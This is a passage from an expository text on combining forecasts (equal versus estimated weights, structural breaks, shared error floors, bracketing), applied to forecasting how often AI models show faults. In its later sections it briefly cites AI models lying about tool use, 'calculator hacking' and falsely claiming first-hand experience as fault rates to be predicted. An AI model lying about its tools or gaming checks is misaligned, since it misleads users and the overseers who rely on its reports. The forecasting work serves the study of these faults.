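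In *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, Clemen (1986) responded to the case for removing all restrictions by arguing that restrictions can improve predictions because they leave fewer parameters to estimate. He found small gains from restricting combinations of forecasts of US national product. This exchange already contained most of the later argument about equal weights, which are the most restrictive choice.

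### The forecast combination puzzle

In practice, weights that are optimal in theory often do worse than a simple average. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed about two hundred works and found almost unanimous agreement that combining improves accuracy. Simple methods often did about as well as complicated ones. In the M-competition, a contest on 1,001 economic time series, the simple average did better than the other combination method the organisers tried. Stock and Watson later found the same pattern in forecasts of output growth for seven developed countries and in 2004 named it the forecast combination puzzle. Simple rules have stayed competitive since. Wang and colleagues report that an equally weighted combination came third on yearly series in the more recent M4 competition.

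Estimated weights do sometimes beat the simple average. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983) tested five ways of estimating weights and found two that did better overall. Qian and colleagues also suspect some publication bias in favor of the simple average, since researchers have little reason to emphasize it when it does badly.

An example from Bates and Granger's paper shows how estimated weights go wrong. It combines linear and exponential trend forecasts of an index of output in the gas, electricity and water sector. Each year's forecasts use only data from earlier years. Clements prints the yearly errors from a later reworking of the example, which let us calculate how several combinations would have performed from 1955 to 1965, once five years of errors were available.

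| Forecast | Sum of squared errors, 1955–65 |
|---|---|
| Linear trend | 244 |
| Exponential trend | 61 |
| Equal weights | 91 |
| Weight of 0.16 on the linear trend, chosen with hindsight | 57 |
| Weight re-estimated every year from earlier errors | 85 |

With hindsight, a combination slightly beats both trends, but a forecaster at the time could not have known to use the weight of 0.16. Until 1960 the linear trend had the better record, so the estimated weight on it stayed close to 1 through 1961. The linear trend then missed by 7.0 points in 1962 and 8.8 in 1963, and the estimated weight adjusted too slowly. Equal weights did slightly worse still, because by the end one trend was much worse than the other.

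The formula assumes unbiased forecasts, but both trends were also biased. Over the whole period from 1950, the exponential forecasts were on average 1.1 points too high and the linear ones 2.1 points too low, so part of the gain came from offsetting biases. Clements reports that correcting the exponential forecast each year by its average past error reduced its sum of squared errors over the full period from 84.4 to 77.0. This was lower than the 78.8 for the combination chosen with hindsight, and the correction used only information available at the time.

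### What it costs to estimate the weights

Most explanations of the puzzle start from the fact that forecasters have to estimate the weights. Rewriting the formula for V(w) shows what a wrong weight costs:

V(w) = V* + D(w − w*)²

D stands for v₁ + v₂ − 2c, the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, so a wrong weight does little harm when the forecasts nearly always agree. Equal weights increase the error variance by D(½ − w*)². With an estimated weight, the increase depends on how far the estimate is from w*. When least squares uses T independent past outcomes, the variance of the estimated weight is about V*/(TD), so the average increase is about V*/T.

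Estimating the weight therefore beats using equal weights only if V*/T is smaller than D(½ − w*)². With variances of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.5, this takes about six past outcomes, although the approximation is rough for so few. With variances of 1 and 1.2 and the same correlation, the best weight is 0.59 and estimation needs about 90 outcomes to do better than equal weights, which raise the error variance only about 1% above its minimum.

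An estimated weight can be far from the best weight and still add little error. For two equally good forecasts with a correlation of 0.9 and 20 past outcomes, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.49, so estimates anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5 would not be unusual. On average, this imprecision increases the squared error by only about one twentieth of the error variance. But if the forecasts later disagree more than they used to, a weight of 1.5 produces a large error.

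Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to this kind of estimation error. When equal weights are best, estimating the weights can only add noise, which raises the mean squared error by roughly the average squared gap between the forecasts combined with equal and estimated weights. Smith and Wallis also support the old practical advice to ignore the covariances and weight each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. For two forecasts with mean squared errors v₁ and v₂, the first forecast's weight is v₂/(v₁ + v₂), which always lies between zero and one. This weight is not optimal when the errors are correlated and the variances differ, but it varies much less from sample to sample. Newbold and Granger had reached the same conclusion about ignoring covariances in 1974 by comparing methods on real series.

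Claeskens and colleagues go further and treat the weight as random from the start. A combination of two unbiased forecasts can then be biased, and the bias equals the covariance between the weight on the first forecast and F₁ − F₂. If that weight tends to be high when the first forecast is the higher of the two, the combination tends to be too high. The variance also grows. When the weight is independent of the forecasts, the extra variance is the variance of the weight times D, as derived above. Once the weight is estimated from data, the combination is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as the better forecast.

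They measured these effects by simulation, with 30 observations for estimating the weight and a million repetitions. When the two forecasts were about equally good, the estimated best weight generally gave an error variance 3% to 4% higher than equal weights, close to the approximation's value of 1/30. The weight that ignores covariances gave almost the same error variance as equal weights. When the forecasts differed a lot in quality, both kinds of estimated weight reduced the variance, by up to about 15%. The bias was negligible in all these simulations, so nearly all the harm from estimating the weight came from the added variance.

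### How much better weights could gain

A small loss of accuracy from estimating the weights can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain is small too. Elliott set out to bound that gain using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict US output and other quantities every quarter. Of 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one had negatively correlated errors, and few had correlations below 0.4. The two forecasters in a pair usually had similar error variances. One would expect these results if forecasters read the same news and are surprised by the same shocks, and if poor forecasters drop out.

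Elliott therefore assumed equal error variances, no negative correlations and no negative best weights. Then the mean squared error of equal weights can exceed that of the best weights by at most 11% for three forecasts and 25% for four. In the extreme case for three, two forecasts have uncorrelated errors and the third's errors correlate at 0.5 with both. If each forecast has an error variance of 1, dropping the third and averaging the other two gives the lowest variance, 0.50, compared with 0.56 for equal weights. If the first two forecasts' errors instead correlate at 0.4, which is low for this survey, and the third's best weight is still zero, equal weights raise the mean squared error by less than 5%.

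Estimating the weights offsets this gain by adding error of about (m − 1)/T of the error variance, for m forecasts and T past outcomes. With three forecasts the added error is 2/T, so a forecaster would need more than 18 past outcomes to benefit from estimated weights, even in the case that favours them most. A developer with a handful of earlier releases has fewer than that for any one kind of fault. Pooling the records of many kinds of fault would give more data, but this would help only if the same weights suit them all, and related faults do not count as independent outcomes.

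A later version of the work, by Elliott and Liao (2025) in *Combining Forecasts*, estimates typical rather than extreme gains by drawing correlation matrices at random under the same restrictions. For four to eight forecasts, the vast majority of gains were below 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 past outcomes, estimating the weights is expected to add 6% to the error, which is more than nearly all the gains. With 200 outcomes, the expected increase in error was still larger than 90% of the gains. These percentages assume that outcome noise is as large as each forecast's own error. With less noise, the choice of weights would matter more.

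The survey data are consistent with this reasoning. In the earlier study, Elliott formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters with at least 15 forecasts in common, estimated weights on the first two thirds of each record and tested them on the rest. Equal weights did better than the estimated weights in 64% of the groups. Elliott and Liao required more than 40 common periods and found that equal weights did better in about half of 6,648 groups. If estimation error is why equal weights do better, a longer record should help estimated weights in this way, though the two studies also cover different years.

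### Matching the best forecast or beating it

Qian and colleagues argue that part of the puzzle arises because researchers use unsuitable methods for the problem at hand. Sometimes one forecast is already about as good as any combination could be, and the sensible aim is to match it without knowing in advance which one it is. They call this combining for adaptation. At other times the forecasts contain different information and a combination can be more accurate than any of them, which they call combining for improvement.

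In one example of adaptation, one forecaster uses the only variable that matters and another always gives the historical average. If the variable's contribution and the noise both have variance 1, the two error variances are 1 and 2 in the long run, and the correlation between the errors is 0.71. The best weight on the second forecast is then zero, as in the table for two forecasts, and equal weights raise the error variance from 1 to 1.25. A method called AFTER, which is designed to match the best single forecast, did well in simulations of this example with 100 observations. Regression did worse than AFTER throughout, and worse than equal weights when the noise was strong.

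When two forecasters each knew one of two quantities, a combination of their forecasts was better than either alone. AFTER lost to equal weights in this case because it is designed to match a single forecast. Regression beat equal weights when the signal was strong and lost to them when it was weak. A study of only one kind of case could find the puzzle of equal weights beating estimated weights, or fail to find it, depending on which method it tested.

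Trying to match the best weighted average adds more unavoidable error than trying to match the best single forecast. For K forecasts and T periods, the added error scales as K log(1 + T/K)/T for the weighted average when T is larger than K², and as log(K)/T for the single forecast. With five forecasts and 50 periods, the first expression is about seven times the second, but this ratio is only a rough guide because both expressions leave out unknown constants.

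Since a forecaster seldom knows which case applies, Qian and colleagues propose running AFTER again, this time on three forecasts: the equal average, the regression and the first AFTER combination. In their simulations, this performed close to the best of the three. The method still needs past outcomes, and three or four provide almost no information for setting the weights in the second round.

### Why comparisons seldom settle the matter

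Many studies report no significant difference between equal and estimated weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. One simulation compared estimated weights with an equal average when the best weight was 0.25. It used half of each sample to fit the forecasts and weights, and the other half to compare the two methods. At every sample size below 1,000, a standard test detected the advantage of the estimated weights less than half the time.

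The formula V* + D(w − w*)² makes this plausible because V(w) is flat near its lowest point, so moderate differences in weight hardly change the average error. Chance variation in the outcomes and in the fitted models easily hides such a small difference. Frazier and colleagues also show that when researchers compare combinations of the same models, the usual test statistic does not follow the normal distribution they assume, which makes the test even less likely to find a difference.

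Their remedy is to fit the models and the weights together. The usual practice is to fit each model for its own accuracy first and then estimate the weights. Joint fitting can choose models that combine well, and in an example with daily stock returns it removed the puzzle entirely. But it requires access to the internals of every model, which nobody has when the forecasts come from economists in a survey or from an outside evaluator. It also means estimating everything at once, and the samples in this literature are far larger than any record of AI releases.

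For most purposes, the low power of the tests is probably not a serious problem. If a thousand outcomes are too few to tell which weights are better, the difference is probably too small to affect a decision. But a gain of 2% may be worth having for a forecaster who makes a very large number of predictions.

### When equal weights fail

The good record of equal weights comes largely from combining forecasts that had already been screened. Qian and colleagues tested this with 20 possible explanatory variables, of which only seven mattered. They ranked the candidate models and combined either the top tenth or larger shares. In one setting, AFTER was 0.2% better than equal weights with the top tenth and 5.5% better with the top 80%. Weights estimated by regression went from 1.7% worse than equal weights to 15.1% worse, because there were more of them to estimate.

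Adding a forecast can make the average less accurate even if the forecast contains no outright error. In the case with two forecasters who each know one quantity, equal weights give an error variance of 1.5. If a third forecaster copies the second, the average gives more weight to the copied quantity and the variance rises to 1.56. If the third has no useful information and always predicts zero, it pulls the average towards zero and the variance becomes 1.89. AFTER's performance hardly changed when Qian and colleagues added forecasts of these kinds.

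Equal weights do worst when there are many poor forecasts with similar errors. Suppose a good forecast has an error variance of 1, and each poor one has an error variance of 4, a correlation of 0.8 with the other poor ones and no correlation with the good one. An equal average of the good forecast and one poor forecast has a variance of 1.25. With four poor forecasts the variance is 2.22, and with nine it is 2.67. The best weights for all ten would put about three quarters of the weight on the good forecast and give a variance of 0.77, which is below 1 because the poor forecasts still add some independent information. If the nine poor forecasts were independent of each other, their errors would mostly cancel and the equal average would have a variance of 0.37.

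This matters for assessors because it is easy to train many of them on the same past results. A developer who averages one demand-based assessor with nine variants that use text embeddings gets a forecast that mostly reflects the embedding variants. One way to prevent this is to average within each family of similar forecasts first and then across the families. Another is to use the median or to drop the most extreme forecasts before averaging. Wang and colleagues note that these two methods are less sensitive to extreme values, but neither would help if most of the forecasts shared the same fault.

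Elliott and Liao find that when equal weights do badly under their restrictions, the weights that perform best in the worst case amount to dropping some forecasts and averaging the rest. They therefore suggest trying the average of every subset of three or more forecasts and choosing the average with the smallest past error. The table gives mean squared errors from their simulations with eight forecasts and 100 past outcomes.

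| Forecasts worth keeping, out of eight | Best weights, if known | Estimated weights | Equal weights | Best subset in past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.614 | 1.735 | 1.530 |
| 5 | 1.200 | 1.293 | 1.304 | 1.263 |
| 7 | 1.143 | 1.230 | 1.156 | 1.214 |

Searching for the best subset avoids nearly all of the loss when most of the forecasts are near-copies that should get no weight. If only one of the eight is unnecessary, the search often drops useful forecasts by chance, and equal weights do better. Elliott's survey data show a similar trade-off for groups of three, where the search also allowed averages of two forecasts. The best subset was most accurate in only 27% of the groups, compared with 45% for equal weights and 28% for estimated weights. But it was least accurate in only 12%, compared with 29% for equal weights and 59% for estimated weights.

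## Why combining helps when every model is wrong

So far, the case for equal weights has been that forecasters have few past outcomes. But they would have a reason to average even with unlimited past data, because the process they are forecasting may change after they fit their models. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, use this possibility to explain why combining works. Their theory leaves out errors from fitting models to small samples, so the gains they describe add to any reduction in those errors.

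The argument has three premises. First, no model matches the process that produces the data, so every model is misspecified. Second, the models are misspecified in different ways, which economists call differential misspecification. Third, the process undergoes location shifts, which are lasting changes in its average level.

### Why the argument needs each premise

If one forecaster had the correct model and the process never changed, their forecast would equal the expected outcome given all past information. No other forecast from the same information could have a lower mean squared error, and averaging this forecast with a different one would increase the error. So if averages keep beating good individual forecasts, at least one of these assumptions must be false.

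Averaging can help even without a break, as long as the models are wrong in different ways. In the earlier case of two forecasters who each know only one of the two unrelated quantities behind the outcome, the average always beats the worse forecast. It also beats the better one if the more variable quantity has less than three times the variance of the other. But a single model that included both quantities would do better than the average. Hendry and Clements expect pooling the information to work better than pooling the forecasts even when one of the explanatory variables shifts, but not when the relationship between those variables and the outcome breaks down.

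Location shifts harm forecasts more than other structural breaks (lasting changes in the process). Suppose a model predicts that a fault will occur 10 times per 100,000 replies in a week when search use is at its usual 20%, and adds or subtracts 0.5 for each percentage point above or below that. If the true effect of search doubles but average search use stays at 20%, the forecasts are too low in some weeks and too high in others, and the errors average out to zero. If instead the fault's average rate rises from 10 to 15, which is a location shift, the forecasts are on average 5 too low until someone refits the model. Clements and Hendry (2010) name unanticipated location shifts as the main cause of unexpectedly poor forecasts in a later survey, *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*.

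They also point out that whether a change counts as a break depends on the model. A jump in search use is a break for a model that uses only the old average rate, and can make its forecast badly wrong. For a model that includes search use, the jump is an ordinary change in an input, so the forecast can remain as accurate as before.

### A break that only one model misses

In the earlier example, a fault's overall rate rises from 12 to 19 per 100,000 replies when search use doubles. One model forecasts 12 for the next release. Another assumes that search use will double and forecasts 19. We leave out noise, so one forecast will be exactly right and the other will miss by d = 7, but the developer cannot tell which.

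Picking one of the two forecasts at random gives an expected squared error of d²/2, or 24.5. Their average, 15.5, is off by 3.5 whichever model is right, so its squared error is d²/4, or 12.25. A developer who knew which model to trust would have no error. If both models had forecast 12 and search use had then doubled, every choice would have given a squared error of d², or 49.

| Errors of the two models | Pick one at random | Average | Know which to trust |
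|---|---|---|---|
| One misses by d, the other is exact | d²/2 | d²/4 | 0 |
| Both miss by d in the same direction | d² | d² | d² |
| One is d too low, the other d too high | d² | 0 | d² |

The known robustness of averaging therefore depends on the models making different errors. In the top row, the average is less accurate than whichever model is right, but over many releases it can still be more accurate than both. Suppose search use doubles before a share q of releases and stays the same before the rest. The mean squared error is then qd² for always forecasting no change, (1 − q)d² for always forecasting a doubling, and d²/4 for averaging the two forecasts. Averaging has a lower error than either model when q is between a quarter and three quarters.

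Outside that range, one model is right so often that it does better alone than in an equal-weight average. If search use doubles before nine releases in ten, the model that predicts doubling has an average squared error of 0.1d². The best possible weight on that model is q, or 0.9, which lowers the error only slightly, to 0.09d².

Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010), in *Forecast Combinations*, derive a similar condition for an outcome that switches at random between two influences. Each forecaster tracks only one influence. If the influences are unrelated and equally variable, and the forecasters measure them exactly, the average of the two forecasts beats both when each influence is in force between about 37% and 63% of the time. If each influence has a variance of 1 and is in force half the time, the mean squared error, excluding outcome noise, is 0.625 for the average and 0.75 for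 either forecaster. If one influence is in force 80% of the time, the error is 0.36 for the forecaster who tracks it and 0.49 for the average.

Hendry and Clements describe averaging as insurance. An average with non-negative weights cannot miss by more than the worst forecast in it, so the forecaster avoids the full error of an unlucky choice. But averaging increases the error whenever the forecaster would have chosen well.

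### When the errors cancel and when they add up

Hendry and Clements tested the argument in simulations where the outcome is the sum of two variables, w and z, plus a little noise. One model uses only w and the other uses only z. In the runs below, they fitted both models to 20 observations, then made the mean of z jump just before the forecast, and repeated this 50,000 times. The table gives mean squared errors. The estimated weights come from applying Bates and Granger's formula to the data from before the jump.

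| Jump in z, in standard deviations | Correlation of w and z | Model with w | Model with z | Equal weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.20 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.64 | 2.52 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.64 | 6.50 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.28 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.25 | 1.47 | 1.76 | 1.83 |
| 1 | −0.75 | 1.64 | 2.54 | 1.94 | 1.49 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 4.65 | 6.52 | 5.38 | 4.13 |

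The gains are large at a correlation of 0.75 because the two models' errors nearly cancel. In the past data w and z rose and fell together, so the coefficient in the model with z alone also includes much of the effect of w. It is about 2.1, although the true value is 1. When z rises by 1 and w stays the same, this model's forecast is about 1.1 too high. The forecast from the model with w alone does not change, so it is 1.0 too low, and the average of the two is almost right.

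At a correlation of −0.75, the same mechanism works against averaging. The coefficient on z is close to zero, so neither forecast responds properly and both are too low by 1.0 or slightly more. Their equally weighted average does worse than the better model. Combining them with the estimated weights does better than either model because one model gets a negative weight, which few forecasters would risk with 20 observations.

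When w and z are unrelated, the model with z has the right coefficient and handles the jump correctly. Averaging still helps if the jump is one standard deviation, because the other model includes w. If the jump is two standard deviations, the error from the other model missing it outweighs this benefit.

In another set of simulations, Hendry and Clements shifted a variable that neither model included. After a shift of 2, both forecasts were about 1.9 too low. Averaging them reduced the mean squared error from 5.35 for the better model to 4.73. About three quarters of the remaining error was squared bias, which averaging did not reduce.

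The table also shows that, with a correlation of 0.75, estimated weights do slightly better than equal weights before the jump but worse after it. A model may have the best record only because no break has hit it yet, and the formula then gives it a high weight just before it fails. Forecasters run the same risk when they drop a model that has added nothing to the others in past data. Hendry and Clements give the example of a simple forecast that adapts quickly, which may look redundant for years beside a detailed economic model and then do better after a break. They conclude that nobody can prove a general rule for dropping such forecasts.

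The COVID-19 recession seems to have had this effect on learned weights. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022) reports that its preferred method of learning weights beat equal weights from 2017 to 2019. After 2019, the variance of the average forecast error changed significantly for growth and inflation. According to the paper, equal weights are probably suitable until more data from the new period are available.

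### Evidence from economic forecasts

The US recession of 2001 is an example of models failing differently. Clements and Hendry recount that building permits and consumer confidence had predicted output well in the past but generally failed to signal this recession, while stock market indicators did better than expected. Stock and Watson found that combining the forecasts from individual indicators reduced the mean squared error by roughly 5%, compared with a forecast from past output growth alone. The gain was modest, but a forecaster who relied on the indicators with the best records would have chosen badly.

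Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann asked whether combining helps more when the forecasts are of very different kinds. They forecast 14 US economic variables at horizons of one to four quarters, 56 cases in all, from 1989 to 2006. The forecasts came from four statistical models and from a survey of professional economists, whose forecasts were averaged. Including the survey might protect against breaks, because economists can react at once to an announced policy change, whereas a model with fixed parameters adapts slowly.

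The survey average beat all four models in 36 of the 56 cases. Averaging it with the four models improved on the survey alone in only 18. The models differed from the survey, as the argument requires, but they were usually less accurate, and equal weighting gave them four fifths of the weight. Averaging the survey with only two of the models beat the survey alone in 22 cases. The main argument for averaging here is that it rarely went badly wrong. By contrast, one of the models, a neural network, had a typical error for unemployment one quarter ahead that was almost five times that of a simple model based on past unemployment.

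They then tried to measure how much of the benefit of averaging comes from breaks. On up to 43 US series, the average forecast from 37 simple models had a mean squared error 0.844 times that of the model with the best record so far. In simulated data without breaks, the ratio was 0.97. When the simulated series switched between the common factors that drove them, the ratio fell to about 0.93, about a third of the way from 0.97 to the 0.844 found in the real data. Changing only the variances of those factors left the ratio at about 0.97.

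Breaks of this kind therefore explain only part of the benefit, as the paper acknowledges. But the experiment did not fully test Hendry and Clements's argument, because it left out location shifts, the changes in a series' average level that they consider most damaging. The simulated factors always averaged zero, so the breaks changed how strongly the series responded to the factors but not the series' average levels.

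### Averaging compared with looking for breaks

Instead of averaging, a forecaster could try to detect each break and react to it. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) compared the two approaches in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*. The monitoring method tests for a break every quarter and, after finding one, gradually shifts weight from a model fitted to all past data to a model fitted only to data from after the break. The alternatives always give recent data more influence, without testing for breaks. One alternative averages the forecasts from models fitted to every possible stretch of recent data, from the shortest to the whole record. A break affects these models differently because they are fitted to different amounts of outdated data.

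In their simulations, averaging over all these stretches raised the typical error by 1% compared with using the full record when the average level of the series never changed. After the largest upward shift they tried, it reduced the error by 27%. Using only the latest 20 observations raised the error by 9% without a shift and reduced it by 42% after the largest one. Monitoring did not raise the error without a shift and reduced it by 18% or less after one, depending on how quickly the forecaster switched to the new model.

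The researchers then applied the methods to 94 British and 97 American economic series. The table shows the typical error relative to that of a model fitted to all past data, averaged over the series, so figures below 1 are improvements.

| Series and period | Monitoring | Latest 40 quarters | Average over all stretches | Average of the robust methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–99 | 0.978 | 0.957 | 0.918 | 0.925 |
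| UK, 2000–08 | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.903 | 0.905 |
| US, 1975–86 | 1.011 | 1.033 | 1.032 | 1.033 |
| US, 1986–97 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| US, 1998–2008 | 0.998 | 1.002 | 0.952 | 0.960 |

Averaging over all stretches was best or joint best on average in every period except the earliest American one, when it was worse than ignoring breaks. A standard test found breaks in 33 of the British series but only 6 of the American ones, so averaging helped most where breaks were most common, which is consistent with the argument. Even so, averaging raised the error by 27% for one British series in the 1990s, while monitoring never raised it by more than 5% in that period.

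The last column shows the results of averaging the robust methods' forecasts, which never beat the best of those methods. Eklund and colleagues suggest that averaging adds little to methods that are already robust. The robust methods all give recent data more influence, so they probably make similar mistakes.

Monitoring did little good because tests detect a break only after it has spoiled several forecasts. Breaks may also be the wrong thing to test for. Rossi (2021) argues in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its accuracy to change, and recommends evaluating the forecasts directly, using local measures of performance instead of long-run averages.

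Simple averages also do worse than weighted ones when a forecaster can model the errors in more detail. *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (2022) combined surveys of professional forecasters in the euro area. Weights that allowed for a common factor in the forecasters' errors did better than weights that ignored it, but they beat equal weights only when the method also assumed that most of the remaining errors were unrelated to each other. That assumption greatly reduces the number of relationships to estimate.

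Sometimes repairing a single model works better than combining. Hendry and Clements reanalyzed Bates and Granger's output index, for which correcting the exponential trend had already done better than the best fixed combination. After they corrected both trends for their average past errors, giving the linear trend any positive weight made the forecast worse than using the exponential trend alone. Forecasting the change from the previous year, which lets the forecast adapt to a new level, reduced the exponential model's sum of squared errors to 59.0, compared with 78.8 for the combination. This kind of adjustment is called an intercept correction, a number added to a forecast to bring it back in line with the data.

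### Do the premises hold for AI systems?

Two of the three premises clearly hold for forecasts of AI behaviour. No available model matches the process that produces a fault, and average rates can change abruptly. For example, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The third premise, that the forecasts fail in different ways, depends on what goes into them.

The change in the model's behaviour affected the two forecasts of lying about tools differently. The simulation ran the new model, so the change was part of its input. The persistence forecast assumed the old rate would continue, so for it the change was a location shift. Averaging the logarithms of the two forecasts gives a combined forecast of 113.5 per 100,000 replies, which is too low by a factor of 1.8. Persistence alone was too low by a factor of 3.2, and the simulation by a factor of only 1.04.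 Averaging would have helped a developer who might otherwise have relied on persistence, but it would have given a much less accurate forecast to one who already trusted the simulation.

The simulated environment may differ from the live one, which seems to be what went wrong with calculator hacking. The persistence forecast avoids this problem because it uses a rate from real use. The two forecasts are good candidates for averaging because they go wrong under different kinds of change.

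Forecasts built from the same evaluations offer much less protection. The twelve assessors that Pacchiardi and colleagues trained for each model are misspecified in different ways, but they share their training data. If users' requests become harder in ways the question text does not reveal, or if a tool stops working, the relationship between the features and success changes for every assessor at once. Hendry and Clements expect all forecasts to fail after such a break, usually in the same direction. Adding a thirteenth assessor trained on the same results would not help, but adding even a crude forecast based on recent live traffic might.

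## Errors that all the forecasts share

A thirteenth assessor trained on the same test results adds little if the other twelve already make most of the same mistakes. One can measure how little by splitting each forecast's error into a part shared by all the forecasts and a part specific to that forecast. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses such a split to study language models that estimate quantities nobody can look up. The method works equally well for behaviour forecasts, where each question becomes a kind of fault and each answer becomes a forecast of how often that fault occurs.

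### The error floor

Let e_jk be the error of forecast k for fault j, measured as the logarithm of the forecast minus the logarithm of the true rate. Then write

e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk

The overall bias μ is the average error across all faults and forecasts. The term c_j is the extra error common to all the forecasts on fault j, and it averages zero across the faults. The shared error for fault j is μ + c_j. The residual u_jk is the error specific to forecast k on fault j, and it averages zero across the forecasts for each fault. Let A be the variance of c_j across faults and B the average variance of the residuals.

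Averaging N forecasts for the same fault leaves μ + c_j unchanged, because every forecast contains it. If the residuals are independent, their average has variance B/N. The cross terms average to zero, so the expected squared error over all the faults is

μ² + A + B/N

More forecasts shrink only the last term, which makes μ² + A a floor.

Suppose that μ is −0.3, so a typical forecast is about 26% below the true rate, and that A is 0.16 and B is 0.25. A single forecast then has an expected squared error of 0.50. Averaging four forecasts reduces it to 0.31, and averaging more cannot bring it below 0.25. After taking square roots and converting back to ratios, the typical error is a factor of 2.0 for one forecast, 1.75 for the average of four, and at least 1.65 however many are averaged.

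Switching from the mean to the median or a trimmed mean does not remove an error that all the forecasts share. If every forecast is too high by the same amount, so are their median and trimmed mean. Fortuna and Bertalanič state the error floor for every combining rule with this property. Switching can help when the residuals are far from symmetric. If nine forecasts in ten are about right and the tenth is a hundred times too high, the median avoids the resulting bias in the mean, but it cannot avoid an error that most of the forecasts make.

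Forecasters may also have their own biases, which cancel only if they differ in sign. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's main experiment, all 15 models had a positive average error. Combining them therefore left a bias as large as the average model's, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.87, the square root of 15. The floor on error applies to rules that use only the forecasts, and a correction learned from past outcomes can reduce error below it.

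### The effective number of forecasts

If there is no overall bias, each forecast has an error variance of A + B, and the errors of two forecasts for the same fault have a correlation of ρ = A/(A + B). The average of N forecasts then has a share (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N of a single forecast's error variance. For independent forecasts, the share would be one over their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasts, which is how many independent forecasts would have the same error as the N correlated ones:

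effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Forecasts averaged | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 6.90 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

The effective number of forecasts can never exceed 1/ρ. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives similar limits for a decision maker who consults several sources with correlated errors, and calls the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes the contribution of one more correlated expert as "usually very little". At a correlation of 0.5, a tenth forecast raises the effective number from 1.80 to 1.82.

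The formula still applies when forecasts are not all equally correlated, as real forecasts never are. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) proved that it gives the mean squared error averaged over every possible group of N forecasters from a pool, if ρ is the average covariance divided by the average variance. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, they estimate ρ at 0.80 to 0.84 for output growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead the economists were forecasting. Averaging even an unlimited number of such economists would therefore be no more accurate than averaging 1.25 independent forecasters for growth, or 1.7 for inflation. For forecasts one quarter ahead, averaging five economists reduces the mean squared error by 16% for growth and 34% for inflation, and averaging fifteen reduces it by 18% and 39%.

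At any correlation between forecasts, averaging two of them gives half of the maximum possible improvement from averaging, five gives 80% and ten gives 90%. The correlation affects only the size of that maximum. These figures describe the average group of forecasts, and Diebold and colleagues note that the best and worst groups of a given size can perform very differently.

An ordinary correlation coefficient can be badly misleading in this formula because it subtracts each forecast's average error first. If two methods both forecast half the true rate on average, with independent residuals, their errors are uncorrelated. The formula would then imply that adding more such methods keeps helping, but the shared bias of −0.69 never shrinks. Calculating ρ from the average squares and products of the raw errors accounts for this bias. In the example with a floor of 0.25, the ordinary correlation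 is 0.39, which implies a limit of 2.6 forecasts. Including the bias raises ρ to 0.5 and lowers the limit to 2, which agrees with the fall in squared error from 0.50 to 0.25.

The correlation between forecasts can also fall while their average becomes less accurate. If the residual variance B in that example rises from 0.25 to 0.75, ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the effective number of forecasts, out of ten, rises from 1.8 to 3.1. But the squared error of their average also rises, from 0.275 to 0.325, because the individual forecasts are noisier and their shared error is as large as before. For this reason, Fortuna and Bertalanič do not accept a lower ρ by itself as evidence of useful diversity.

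The formula also needs the correlations between forecasters' errors, which are easy to confuse with the correlations between their forecasts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models the correlation between experts' judgements. It cites a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages of advertising the magazine would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Part of such agreement is a good sign, because accurate forecasts track the outcome and therefore each other.

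### Bracketing

Averaging two forecasts reduces the typical error only if they fall on opposite sides of the true value, which *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) calls bracketing. Suppose the true rate of a fault is 10 per 100,000 replies. Forecasts of 8 and 14 bracket it. They miss by 3 on average, but their average is 11, which misses by only 1. Forecasts of 6 and 8 are both too low. They also miss by 3 on average, and their average of 7 misses by 3 as well.

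When two forecasts err on the same side, the absolute error of their average equals the average of their absolute errors. When they err on opposite sides, the error of their average is smaller than that average by the smaller of the two errors. Averaging therefore never does worse than the typical forecaster, and it does better if the forecasts ever err on opposite sides. Larrick and Soll found that people commonly and mistakenly expect the average of two estimates to be no more accurate than the average judge.

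The average of two forecasts beats the better one only if they fall on opposite sides of the true value and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. On the log scale, the simulation and persistence forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would claim first-hand experience met both conditions. The forecasts for harassment were all too low, so averaging them could not beat the best one.

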